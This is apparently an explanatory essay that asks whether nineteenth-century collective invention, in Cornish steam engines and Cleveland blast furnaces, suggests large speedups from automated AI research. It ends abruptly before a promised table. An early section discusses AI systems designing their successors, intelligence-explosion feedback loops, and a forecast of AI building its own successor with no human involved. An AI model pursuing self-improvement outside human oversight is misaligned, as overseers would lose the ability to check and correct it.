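# What historical collective invention suggests about speedups from automated AI research

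## The argument from past invention to automated AI research

In collective invention, competing firms or inventors freely share the design and performance of what they build, and each improves on the others' work. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term in 1983 to describe the ironmasters of Cleveland, in north-east England, who told competitors how they had built their blast furnaces and how well the furnaces ran. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, described the same practice among builders of steam pumping engines in Cornwall. The survey *Knowledge Sharing among Inventors* adds examples from steel and textile machinery, and argues that inventors shared knowledge this way long before open-source software, though many people think the practice began there.

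The machines in Cleveland and Cornwall improved steadily, in small steps, over decades. That history is relevant now because AI companies are handing a growing share of their research to their own AI systems. Suppose a laboratory could run a hundred thousand research agents at once, each a running copy of an AI system that carries out research tasks with little human direction. Suppose every agent could also read all the others' results immediately. Does the history of shared invention give any reason to expect that AI would then improve much faster?

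A related argument is that because humanity collectively solves problems that no individual could, a large population of AI agents should reach a collective intelligence far above that of any one agent. The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a friendly but critical reply to an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues, describes this as an AI industry narrative that leading journals like to promote. The comparison with the nineteenth-century cases is narrower and easier to check, because one can measure whether a steam engine raises more water per bushel of coal than the last one.

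### Terms

Density is the number of capable inventors or researchers close enough to learn from one another. It is higher for thirty engine-builders in one mining district than for thirty equally good ones scattered over a continent. A knowledge spillover is a benefit that one party's discovery gives to others who did not pay for it. For example, an ironmaster risks money on a taller furnace, which turns out to burn less fuel, and a neighbour who hears about the result builds a tall one from the start.

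Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, and drawing conclusions. For example, a system might decide to try a new way of training a small model, run the trial, and drop the idea if the results are poor. A system that only writes the code a person asked for does part of the job. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, uses "automated AI R&D" more broadly, for any use of AI that accelerates the work, up to the case where AI systems drive all of it. Two people who disagree about whether automation has arrived may just be using the word differently.

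A speedup is the pace of progress with a change, divided by the pace without it. If a laboratory's training methods improve as much in six months as they would otherwise have improved in a year, the speedup in training methods is 2. Nobody observes the pace without the change, so people usually substitute last year's pace. But the laboratory had fewer chips last year, so this comparison mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the added chips.

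The size of the speedup also depends on what is being measured. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also distinguishes researchers' labour from the progress it produces. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling labour. Labour is also different from headcount. One person who thinks, reads and types ten times faster might get ten times as much valuable work done per hour, but ten people do not. This difference between headcount and speed is the important one for a hundred thousand agents, because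 adding agents increases headcount.

### Ideas, furnaces and chips

Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it leaves less for everyone else. A furnace is rival, and so is a chip: while it runs one experiment it cannot run another. An idea is nonrival. The design of a tall furnace serves fifty ironmasters as well as it serves one. (This does not make ideas free for all. A firm can patent a design or keep it secret, and collective invention is peculiar because firms with something to hide choose not to hide it.)

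Sharing therefore looks worthwhile, because one agent's discovery can improve the work of all the others for little more than the effort of reading it. But Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the same property makes repeated work nearly worthless. Doubling all the labour, capital and land that go into making a rival good at least doubles output, because the producers can do the same thing twice. If the inputs to research double, however, the two teams may write the same paper, and the second copy adds nothing to the first. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

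Research agents are partly nonrival and partly rival goods. A trained model is a file, so a laboratory can copy its skills without using them up, which no employer could do with a skilled engineer. But each running copy takes up chip capacity that other work could use.

### Four premises

The argument from history to a speedup in AI research goes like this:

1. Sharing and density raised the rate of invention in the historical cases.
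2. Populations of research agents would have more of both.
3. What held invention back then is what holds AI research back now.
4. So a large speedup follows.

Line 4 is the conclusion, but the word "large" adds a premise that is not in the other three lines.

Testing premise 1 requires evidence that improvement sped up when sharing began, or was faster than in comparable places where builders kept their secrets, and that expensive coal or growing demand doesn't explain the difference. Nuvolari argues for the importance of sharing against an older tradition that credits heroic inventors such as James Watt and Richard Arkwright, and against economists who credit the patent system for rewarding them. Some evidence supports the patent view. If spillovers between neighbours drove invention, inventors should cluster near producers. But Naomi Lamoreaux and Kenneth Sokoloff, whose work Nuvolari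 reviews, found that in the American glass industry production clustered in some places and patents in others, and they credited the intermediaries who bought and sold patents in the latter. Clean comparisons are hard to find because some inventors shared and patented at the same time, as *Knowledge Sharing among Inventors* documents. There is probably also selection bias, because historians are less likely to write about districts where everyone shared and nothing improved.

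Trammell notes that new agents can start with the same weights (the numbers that training fixes in a model) and background information, and can pass each other code and experiment logs without years of education. This makes Premise 2 seem obvious, but density counts only researchers who can learn from one another, and copies of one model may have little to teach each other. Trammell considers this a severe limitation at present, because the copies share their biases. For example, Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Trammell thinks further work on the models should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. To test how far this has progressed, researchers could give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the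 same amount of time, then look for the size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

The ironmasters shared with rivals, whereas a hundred thousand agents inside one company share with colleagues. Allen's own list of the sources of invention separates company research laboratories from collective invention. AI companies tend towards secrecy with one another. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic opened internal data to outside reviewers, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Since collective invention works by accelerating other developers, the corporate laboratory may be the closer precedent. Labcompare's *Study: AI May Have as Much Impact as the Industrial Revolution* reports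 on a study of 1.6 million historical patents that compares AI with the industrial research of the early twentieth century, on the grounds that AI could also lower the cost of coordination.

Premise 3, the easiest of the four to overlook, concerns bottlenecks. Sharing helps inventors who are held back by not knowing what others have tried. If that was the main bottleneck for nineteenth-century builders but AI researchers mainly face a different one, the history could be accurate and still be a poor guide to AI. The obvious candidate is research compute, the computing power available for running experiments and research agents. Cleveland's ironmasters devoted few resources to looking for new knowledge, according to Nuvolari; they built furnaces to make iron, and each furnace also served as a trial. An AI experiment seldom covers its own cost in this way, since it uses chips that could have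 been serving customers. Some experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, however many agents are available. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions other possible limits, including chip fabrication, the electricity grid and the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The direct test is to add agents while holding research compute fixed, then add compute while holding the number of agents fixed, and see which speeds up progress.

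AI research resembles past collective invention more closely in the work itself than in its bottlenecks. Collective invention produced mostly incremental improvements, and Clark argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI advances in much the same way. In Clark's account, people scale up a system that works, fix what breaks and scale again, and a new idea on the level of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) comes only every few years. Anthropic gives a nearly identical account, but Clark is one of its founders, so the two accounts are hardly independent.

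Evidence for the word "large" would be a speedup measured against a stated baseline, with the agents' contribution separated from that of additional chips. Even this might not settle the argument. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards high degrees of automation or a much earlier plateau, and the two camps started from different assumptions about how AI research works. A laboratory's heavy use of AI can look like the start of a self-improvement loop to one observer and something like the move from paper to spreadsheets to another.

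### Three kinds of speedup

"AI research will speed up" can mean that the level of technology jumps once and then grows at its old rate, that the growth rate rises and stays higher, or that the growth rate keeps rising. A made-up index of technical performance shows how much these outcomes differ. It starts at 100 and would grow by 10% a year without a speedup.

| What changes | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
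|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 161 | 259 |
| The level doubles at once, then grows 10% a year | 220 | 322 | 519 |
| Growth rises to 20% a year and stays there | 120 | 249 | 619 |
| Growth starts at 20% and the rate rises by a fifth each year | 120 | 365 | 5,662 |

After one year, nobody could tell the lasting rise from the acceleration. The one-time jump stays ahead of the lasting rise for about eight years before falling behind. Real jumps also take time, so a jump still under way looks like faster growth. A laboratory that measures a speedup of 2 over a single year therefore can't tell whether it is seeing a one-time jump, a lasting rise or an acceleration.

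Sharing could produce a one-time gain, faster growth, or accelerating growth. If rivals only tell each other what the best of them already knows, the laggards catch up and the gain stops there. If sharing keeps giving each round of improvement a better starting point, growth may stay higher for as long as the sharing lasts. Acceleration requires a loop in which the improved technology does the improving. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 of an "intelligence explosion" that would follow the first smarter-than-human machine. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines a version in which AI systems that speed up AI research set off a runaway feedback loop. Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how much research can go on in parallel. In Trammell's account, lasting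 acceleration depends on how quickly the means of coordinating ever more agents improve. If they improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

The nineteenth-century cases provide little evidence for or against accelerating progress in AI. A better blast furnace made cheaper iron but did not design the next furnace, whereas a better AI system might design its successor. The absence of explosive progress in Cleveland or Cornwall is therefore weak evidence against explosive progress in AI.

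### Where automation stands in December 2026

AI research is already partly automated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so by the strict definition above, choosing questions remains largely a human job.

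OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The company wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI models seem to be worse at inventing new techniques than at carrying out defined tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

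Even so, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credits much of the change to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In May, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved.

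## Steam engines in Cornwall before and after open reporting, 1769–1870

Cornwall's steam engines are an unusually good test of whether sharing sped up invention, because one number measures most of what their owners wanted. That number is an engine's duty, the pounds of water it raised one foot by burning one bushel of coal. Engineers had estimated the duty of individual engines since the eighteenth century, and from 1811 the Cornish mines published it monthly.

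### Dear coal and Watt's patent

Cornwall's copper and tin mines kept flooding. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could keep a mine dry, but it used a great deal of fuel because it heated and cooled its cylinder on every stroke. This was acceptable at coal mines, but Cornwall had no coal, so its mines had to ship it from Wales, and it was the largest running cost of an engine.

John Smeaton worked on the problem by building a small model of Newcomen's engine and varying one part at a time. In 1772 he built an engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double that of earlier engines. In 1769 James Watt had patented the separate condenser, a second vessel in which the steam turned back into water so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Watt's pumping engines reached a duty of 18 million at first and 26 million once the design had settled. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton,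 put up 49 of them in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, by Nuvolari's count.

Boulton and Watt charged each mine a third of the money it saved on fuel by using their engine instead of a Newcomen engine. Where a Newcomen engine as good as Smeaton's would have burned 100 bushels of coal, a Watt engine with a duty of 26 million burned about 36. The mine bought those 36 bushels and paid Boulton and Watt the price of another 21, so it spent the price of about 57 bushels instead of 100. But the charges peaked in winter, when the mines had the most water to pump and produced the least ore, and a mine found out what it owed only afterwards.

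The patent also delayed other people's improvements. It covered every engine with a separate condenser, and an Act of Parliament had extended it to 1800. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower developed a compound engine, which used steam in two cylinders in succession. Boulton and Watt refused to license their invention and obstructed his attempts to perfect the engine. Some mines installed unlicensed engines, and after a long dispute the courts upheld the patent in 1799. After it expired the next year, the Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt.

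Anyone could now build on Watt's design, but hardly anyone did for eleven years. Free access was not enough to make people improve the engine. In the example above, the end of the royalty cut the mine's bill from the price of 57 bushels to the price of 36, though the engine had not improved. Nuvolari says the mines' investors were content with this saving and neglected their engines.

### Lean's Engine Reporter and the Cornish engine

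In 1811 a group of mine managers, or "captains", decided to publish a monthly report on the engines' performance to spread the best practice quickly and make the engineers compete. They appointed a respected captain, Joel Lean, to compile it, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* appeared until 1904. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* reprints parliamentary evidence from Thomas Lean, who told a committee that nearly all the miners in Cornwall employed him to inspect their engines.

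At about the same time, the engineer Richard Trevithick built the first engine of what became the Cornish type. It kept Watt's condenser but used high-pressure steam. Cornish engines worked at 30 to 50 pounds per square inch, compared with no more than about 10 for Watt's. High pressure made it worthwhile to cut off the steam supply early in the stroke and let the steam already in the cylinder expand to push the piston the rest of the way, which used less steam per stroke. Trevithick did not patent the engine, so others were free to copy it.

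The *Reporter*'s monthly table had a row for each engine. As Nuvolari (2004) explains in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, which draws on joint work with the economist Bart Verspagen, the row named the engine, its mine and the engineer in charge. It gave the diameter of the cylinder, the load on the piston, the size and depth of the pumps, the length and number of strokes, the coal burned and the duty. Lean calculated the duty like this:

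duty = (weight of water in the pumps × length of the pump stroke × number of strokes) ÷ bushels of coal

Suppose an engine lifts 50,000 pounds of water 8 feet at each stroke, makes 200,000 strokes in a month and burns 2,000 bushels of coal. Its duty is 40 million.

None of the four measurements was exact. Lean calculated the weight of water from the volume of the pumps, and tests in the 1830s found that the true weight was between 4% and 13.5% lower. An engineer could inflate an engine's reported duty by shortening its stroke, because the formula assumed a fixed length. The number of strokes was harder to fake, because it was recorded by a locked counter and only the reporter had the key. John Taylor, who ran several of the largest mines, checked the published duties against his mines' spending on coal and found that the savings were real. Errors that stayed about the same from year to year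 would distort the level of duty more than its growth.

An engineer could use a rival's figures to find out which changes were worth copying. In 1825 Samuel Grose wrapped the pipes, cylinder and boilers of an engine at the Wheal Hope mine to keep the heat in. The engine's duty passed 60 million, when good engines elsewhere reached a little over 40 million. Grose did the same on a larger engine at Wheal Towan, which passed 80 million. Arthur Woolf, one of Grose's main competitors, then added the same wrapping to an engine he was moving between mines, and its duty rose sharply. Engineers could also compare results across the whole table. The Leans noticed that duty rose with the size of the cylinder up to a diameter of about 80 inches and then fell, so engineers could tell how large a cylinder to build.

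But the table left out some of the most useful facts. It did not give boiler pressure until the late 1840s, and it never gave the point at which an engine cut off its steam. Engineers learned these things by talking to one another and visiting engines that had done well. The *Reporter* therefore served partly as a guide to which engines were worth visiting.

### Why the mines and engineers shared

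Nuvolari gives three conditions that made sharing worthwhile. One was the poor state of theory. Nobody could calculate in advance how a design change would affect an engine's duty. As late as 1838, the engineer G. H. Palmer used the prevailing theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, about a decade after the best Cornish engines had passed 80 million. The best guide to designing a new engine was therefore the record of previous ones, and pooling records gave engineers more engines to learn from than any of them had alone.

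The investors also had reasons to help one another. They usually divided a mine into 64 shares. Many held shares in several mines, so a better engine at a neighbouring mine might earn them money directly. Cheaper pumping across the district also raised the value of all the ore there. Taylor wrote in 1830 that the investors were "not the partisans of any individual engineer or engine maker".

Finally, the engineers were independent consultants whom the mines hired job by job, so a high published duty served as an advertisement. Nuvolari found that, until 1848, engineers with more engines in the *Reporter* tended to have a higher duty on their best engine, but not a higher average duty. One spectacular engine seems to have won more work than a reliable set of ordinary ones, which would have encouraged engineers to take risks.

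Resentment of Boulton and Watt probably also helped. When Woolf offered the mines a patented compound engine in return for a share of the fuel savings, most of them waited for the patent to expire in 1818. Other mines also avoided the compound engine that James Sims patented in 1841, although the first one built had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* also describes an attempt to copy the *Reporter* elsewhere. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1855, offered its members similar reports on their boilers, but identified each firm by a number and gave its name only with its consent. Few steam users joined. Anonymous reports could still spread good practice but could do little for an engineer's reputation.

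The patent records fit this account less neatly than they first appear to. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam-engine patents that Nuvolari counts between 1750 and 1852, although they were building the most efficient engines in the country. Eight of the 14 date from before the *Reporter*. In a later and larger count, which includes patents that Woolf took out while working in London, Nuvolari found that Cornwall's share fell from 9.4% up to 1812 to 0.9% afterwards. But the number of Cornish patents only fell from 12 to 9, and the share fell so far because patents elsewhere rose from 116 to 998. Up to 1812 Cornwall had more steam-engine patents than any other county outside London and Middlesex, and afterwards its engineers stayed out of a national boom in patenting. Grose left the heat-saving system unpatented after a friend had advised him to protect it, which is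 better evidence of this than the fall in Cornwall's share.

### How much faster the engines improved

Nuvolari concludes that sharing markedly accelerated technical progress. Measuring that acceleration requires the growth rate of duty before and after 1811, calculated separately for the best engines and the average. The evidence for the years after 1811 is good. In his 1844 treatise on the Cornish engine, William Pole reported that since 1821 average duty had risen from 28 million to above 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to above 100 million. The earlier evidence is thin. Nobody published an average for the district before the *Reporter*, whose first engines clustered around 20 million, and the best duty for 1811 in the table below assumes that the best Watt engines performed neither better nor worse after eleven slack years.

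| Period | Best engines (millions) | Growth a year | Average engine (millions) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1772–1800 | 9.45 to 26 | 3.7% | unknown | unknown |
| 1800–1811 | 26 to 26 (assumed) | 0% | unknown | unknown |
| 1811–1840 | 26 to 100 | 4.8% | 20 to 50 | 3.2% |

Comparing the average engine of 1811 with the best engine of 1840 gives a more dramatic 5.7% a year, but this mixes the columns and doesn't describe any real engine or group of engines.

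The size of the speedup depends heavily on which earlier period stands in for growth without sharing.

| Baseline for the best engines | Growth a year | Implied speedup after 1811 |
|---|---|---|
| 1772–1800, from Smeaton's engine to Watt's mature design | 3.7% | 1.3 |
| 1772–1811, the same with the slack years added | 2.6% | 1.8 |
| 1777–1800, from Watt's early engines (18 million) to the mature design | 1.6% | 3.0 |
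| 1800–1811, the slack years alone | 0% | no finite value |

The comparison with 1772–1800 is probably the fairest, because each period contains one major invention, the condenser in the earlier and high-pressure steam in the later. But the result is sensitive to the duty assumed for 1800 and 1811. One of Boulton and Watt's best Cornish engines reached a little over 30 million in 1814–15. If the best engines were already reaching 30 million in both 1800 and 1811, duty grew at 4.2% a year in both periods and the speedup disappears. The case for a large speedup therefore depends on comparing the *Reporter*'s years with the later years of Watt's monopoly, or with the lull that followed.

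No speedup can be calculated for the average engine, because the first average dates from the year the sharing began. Some of the growth after 1811 must also have been recovery from years of neglect. If engines designed for 26 million had fallen to 20 million, restoring them would account for a fifth of the rise from 20 million to 50 million.

### Was it the sharing?

Three changes came close together: Watt's patent expired in 1800, the *Reporter* began in 1811, and Trevithick built the high-pressure engine at about the same time. The patent's expiry was probably not enough by itself, given the slack years that followed. It may still have been necessary, because Trevithick's engine used a condenser and would have needed Watt's permission before 1800.

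High-pressure steam is harder to rule out. The historian Donald Cardwell estimated its contribution using an engine at the Fowey Consols mine, which reached 125 million in an 1835 trial. The hotter the steam, the larger the share of its heat that a perfect engine can turn into work. That share is 22.8% at the temperatures of a Watt engine and 31.5% at those of the Fowey engine, an improvement of about 40%. But the Fowey engine did more than four times as well as the best Watt engines. Nuvolari infers that most of the gain came from accumulated small improvements, and that higher pressure mattered mainly in the early years.

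Cardwell's calculation probably underestimates the contribution of high pressure. It covers how much hotter steam raised the maximum theoretical efficiency, but real engines ran far below that maximum. High pressure also helped them get closer to it by making it worthwhile to cut off the steam early, which saved little fuel at low pressure. Pole's figures and the assumed 26 million for 1811 imply that the best engines improved by about 6% a year until 1821, while engineers were learning to use high-pressure steam, and by about 4% a year from 1821 to 1840.

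The timing within the *Reporter*'s years is more informative. Nuvolari finds three bursts, in roughly 1811–1818, 1826–1834 and 1838–1842, in which the best engines improved faster than the rest. The first two ended with the average engine catching up. The burst of 1826–1834 is the best evidence that sharing helped. By then high-pressure steam was familiar and Watt's patent had long expired, and the gains came from insulation, better valves and earlier cut-off, which engineers could copy from one another. Even so, only a handful of the about 60 engineers and partnerships that appear in the *Reporter* between 1811 and 1876 ever competed for the highest duty. Most of the others seem to have waited until a new design had been proven, so an additional engineer in the district would usually have been another imitator.

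A further complication is that duty rose during a copper mining boom, when mines were buying many new engines. It was easier to try a new design in a new engine, because stopping a working one risked flooding the mine. Nuvolari split the growth in average duty between new engines and improvements to old ones, and found that new engines contributed more than twice as much in each of three seven-year periods between 1814 and 1835. (The true ratio may be a little lower, because some "new" engines had only moved from another mine.) However freely engineers shared their results, they could run only as many full trials of a new design as the mines would pay for, and a trial could take months of running day and night.

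Nuvolari uses a model by the economist Conlisk to connect these influences. In the model, firms build new plants in each period, and each plant's productivity is a random draw centred on the average of the best existing plants. Average productivity grows faster if the draws vary more widely, if firms build more plants, or if designers learn from a smaller and better group of leaders. The *Reporter* helped designers learn from the leaders by showing everyone which engines were best. High-pressure steam widened the range of possible results, and the copper boom paid for more engines. All three conditions were favourable in Cornwall between 1811 and 1840, so we cannot credit the whole rise in duty to sharing.

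Cornish engineers led the development of high-pressure engines that used steam expansively, and Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, discuss why the rest of Britain was slow to follow. Lancashire is a poor comparison because its coal was cheap and its cotton mills needed a smooth turning motion, which the Cornish engine could not easily provide. London is a better comparison because coal cost more there than in Cornwall and its waterworks, like the mines, needed engines to pump water. Yet no London waterworks installed a high-pressure pumping engine until 1838, and even then the managers insisted on a penalty if it failed to average a duty of 90 million over a year. Expensive coal was evidently not enough to produce a Cornish engine. It also doesn't explain the timing in Cornwall, where duty kept rising while the price of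 coal fell. But London presumably had far fewer pumping engines than the mining district, and so fewer chances to experiment. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the *Reporter* from the effect of engine density.

Sharing probably sped up the improvement of Cornish engines, mainly by bringing ordinary engines closer to the best ones and by giving the leaders a better starting point. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much it helped. The gap between good and bad engines still widened until the 1840s, because mines kept their old engines running while new ones improved rapidly.

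### Why duty stopped rising

The duty of the best engines peaked in the early 1840s, and average duty began to fall towards the end of the decade. The single-cylinder engine had reached its practical limits. At pressures of around 50 pounds per square inch, each opening of the steam valve hit the piston and pump rods with a violent shock, and parts broke. Engineers started to give up some fuel economy for engines that lasted longer. A local newspaper, the *West Briton*, put the sensible limit at 70 million, beyond which wear and breakages outweighed the coal saved. Sims's compound engine and a piston redesigned by the partners Hocking and Loam were both meant to soften the shock, but neither was widely adopted.

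This explains the levelling-off in duty better than the fall. Nuvolari thinks the main causes of the fall were poorer coal and more pumping through sloping shafts, where friction was higher. The share of reported engines pumping through such shafts rose from 44% in 1840 to 68% in 1860. Many contemporaries blamed deeper mines, but Nuvolari finds that although the load on the pistons rose, the engines made fewer strokes a minute and did no more work overall. Copper mining was also in decline, and the mines had less reason to pay for experiments. New engines had driven the earlier improvement, but after 1835 their average duty was lower than that of the engines already in place.

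Sharing also declined. The *Reporter* covered 52% of the pumping engines listed in 1834, 40% in 1838 and 13% in 1864. Pole complained in 1844 that some mines had withdrawn to save the reporter's small fee, and predicted that duty would fall without the stimulus of publication. Duty did fall, but the published figures cover only engines still in the *Reporter*, so withdrawal cannot have affected them directly. At most, it left their engineers with fewer rivals to learn from and compete against. Mines may also have withdrawn because they were no longer learning much from the reports. Large engines were always more likely to be reported than small ones, so the published average overstates duty across the district.

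## Blast furnaces in Cleveland, 1850–1875

The Cleveland ironmasters, whose openness led Robert Allen to coin the term "collective invention", worked in a much younger district than the Cornish engineers. James (2013), in *Growth and Transition in the Cleveland Iron and Steel Industry*, counts only one iron-smelting firm among those established before 1850 on Teesside, the area around Middlesbrough and the lower River Tees. In 1850 the ironmasters found a thick bed of ironstone a few miles from Middlesbrough, and within 25 years the district was producing more iron than any other in the world. Nobody published monthly figures for Cleveland's furnaces like those the Leans published for Cornish engines, so it is harder to tell how fast the furnaces improved than what limited the number of experiments.

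### How height and heat saved fuel

A blast furnace is a brick-lined tower that turns iron ore into molten iron. Workers tip ore, limestone and coke (coal baked until it is mostly carbon) into the top, and an engine blows air in near the bottom. The coke burns and gives off carbon monoxide, which rises through the ore and removes its oxygen. The iron melts and collects at the bottom, while the limestone combines with ash and other impurities to form a liquid waste called slag. Coke supplies both the heat and the gas that frees the iron, and a furnace burned a great deal of it.

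In a taller furnace, the rising gas spends longer among the ore, so it gives the ore more heat and removes more of its oxygen. The ore then reaches the hottest part of the furnace already warm and partly reduced to iron, so it needs less coke there. But once the gas leaves the top fairly cool, extra height recovers little more heat. The heavier column of material can also crush the coke and block the flow of gas.

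The other way to save fuel was to heat the air before blowing it into the furnace. This saved more fuel than the heater burned, though early critics had thought it pointless because heating the air took fuel too. Turner (1908) explains the saving in *The Metallurgy of Iron*. Carbon in the lower part of a furnace burns only halfway, to carbon monoxide, and releases 2,473 units of heat, while the same carbon burned completely in a separate heater releases 8,080. Using less coke also left less ash, which took less limestone and heat to turn into slag. With less coke in the furnace there was more room for ore, so each furnace made more iron.

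J. B. Neilson patented the hot blast in 1828, but his first heater only warmed the air to about 200°F. Later heaters sent the air through iron pipes and reached about 1,000°F. Around 1860, E. A. Cowper replaced the pipes with a stove, a chamber full of firebrick. Operators burned waste gas from the furnace inside the stove until the bricks were red hot, then shut off the gas and blew cold air through the bricks on its way to the furnace. With two stoves, one could heat up while the other heated the air. These stoves usually reached about 1,500°F.

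Allen's *Collective invention* (1983) traces the increases in furnace height and blast temperature in Cleveland from 1850 to 1875. Nuvolari reports in *Collective Inventions* that the furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet and the blast temperature rose from 600 to 1,400°F, and calls the resulting gain in fuel efficiency dramatic.

Height and temperature describe a furnace's design rather than its performance, which duty measured for Cornish engines, so a steady rise in temperature need not mean a steady fall in fuel use. Lowthian Bell, one of the leading Cleveland ironmasters, found that raising the blast from 1,000 to 1,700°F saved only one hundredweight (a twentieth of a ton) of fuel per ton of iron. If Bell was right, the last few hundred degrees of Cleveland's temperature rise saved very little fuel.

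Output per furnace is another rough measure. James's figures for Teesside and nearby Darlington imply that an average furnace made about 6,400 tons of iron in 1861 and 13,400 tons in 1871. But a bigger furnace makes more iron even if it saves no fuel, so the doubling doesn't show that efficiency doubled.

### How a change spread from firm to firm

Suppose the best furnace in the district is 60 feet tall, and a firm that needs a new one builds it at 65. After some months, the firm knows how much coke the furnace burns per ton of iron, and other firms learn the results when its engineer describes them at a meeting or a visitor asks. If the furnace has done well, the next firm to build tries 70 feet; otherwise it stays at 60 or looks for another explanation, and avoids repeating the mistake. In Allen's account, each new builder started from the changes that had proved profitable and took them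 further.

In *Open source software development*, Nuvolari writes that a firm could choose between ordering a "leading edge" furnace, taller and hotter than any before it, and copying the best design already known to be safe. Allen found examples of both.

The ironmasters and their engineers shared results through papers at engineering societies, articles in technical journals, visits and conversation. Engineers also carried knowledge between firms when they changed jobs. One example is John Gjers, a Swede who came to England in 1851. According to the obituaries in *John Gjers* (Grace's Guide), he managed the blast furnaces at the Ormesby works from 1855 to 1861, while the works was introducing a hotter blast and learning to use its waste gas. He moved to another Middlesbrough firm in 1862, and the furnaces he designed for it two years later made him famous in the trade. He also rebuilt furnaces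 in other districts, including a set in Derbyshire that he raised from 48 to 60 feet. By 1871 he owned a works, and gave the Iron and Steel Institute a paper describing it and the gradual growth of Cleveland's furnaces.

Engineers had more reason to present papers on their successes than on their failures, but a 70-foot furnace that worked badly would have been hard to hide from neighbouring firms.

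Gjers's career also complicates the claim that Cleveland's inventors did without patents. Nuvolari says that firms did not normally patent the new knowledge they released, which seems right for furnace height and blast temperature. But Gjers patented a hoist and a kiln, and the firebrick stoves that Ormesby adopted were also patented. Pipe stoves typically reached about 1,000°F, so builders probably needed the firebrick stoves to reach 1,400°F. Builders learned from one another what blast temperature was worth aiming for, but much of the equipment that produced it came from inventors who expected to be paid.

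### Why the ironmasters shared

Allen called it "extremely puzzling" that firms gave design and cost information even to potential competitors. If better furnaces made everyone's iron cheaper to make, the price would fall and the firm that released the information would lose income. Three parts of his explanation resemble the conditions in Cornwall.

No theory could predict how a new furnace would perform, and each firm had built only a few. A firm that told others about its latest furnace could expect to hear about theirs before it built another.

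Published results also helped consulting engineers, who moved from firm to firm, win their next job. *Collective invention* (2004), a blog post that summarises Allen's paper, adds that managers sometimes pursued their own professional ambitions at the expense of their firm's profits. Firms also competed to have the largest furnace or the highest output, and they could win only by revealing their figures.

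Most of the ironmasters owned ore mines in the district or had rights to mine there, which gave them a financial reason to help one another. If better furnaces cut the cost of smelting a ton of iron by five shillings and the price of iron stayed the same, smelters could pay up to five shillings more for the ore used to make it. An ironmaster with ore to mine therefore gained when furnaces across the district became more efficient, including those of his competitors.

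This reason depends on the price of iron staying roughly steady as Cleveland's output grew. Allen thought it would, because Cleveland was a small part of the world industry. That was clearly true in the 1850s, but by 1873 the district made more than a tenth of the world's pig iron (the crude iron blast furnaces produce), so further growth there could have pushed the price down. The incentive to share was probably weaker at the end of Allen's period than at the beginning.

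Designs were also hard to keep secret, because building and starting a furnace involved outside consultants and many workers, whom the blog post describes as poorly paid and easily bribed. Most improvements were too small to patent. Because neither secrecy nor patents gave much protection, firms had little to lose by discussing their designs.

The economist von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, doubts that the ironmasters were as open as they looked. He suspects they were trading know-how, giving their best information only to people who could offer something in return. He had found that 10 of the 11 American steelmakers he studied in the 1980s traded know-how with other producers, sometimes including direct rivals, and expected the favour to be returned. Cleveland's firms could have kept their most valuable knowledge out of print, or published it only after it had stopped being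 an advantage, and their published papers would look much the same as if they had shared everything freely.

Testimony from Eugène Schneider, a French ironmaster, points the other way. He told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that he had found "everybody telling his neighbour" in Cleveland, and that firms told strangers too. But he meant strangers whom the firms had admitted to their works, and the firms may have welcomed a distinguished foreign visitor more warmly than a local competitor. His testimony shows that the firms talked freely to some outsiders, but not whether a newcomer with nothing to offer would have learned as much.

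### Experiments depended on new furnaces

Cleveland's firms had no research budgets, so their experiments were a by-product of building furnaces for production. This severely limited how fast any one firm could improve. In Allen's account, the rate of investment in new furnaces therefore limited how fast the district could invent.

Suppose 20 firms each build one furnace a year. The table shows how much each firm can learn under different conditions.

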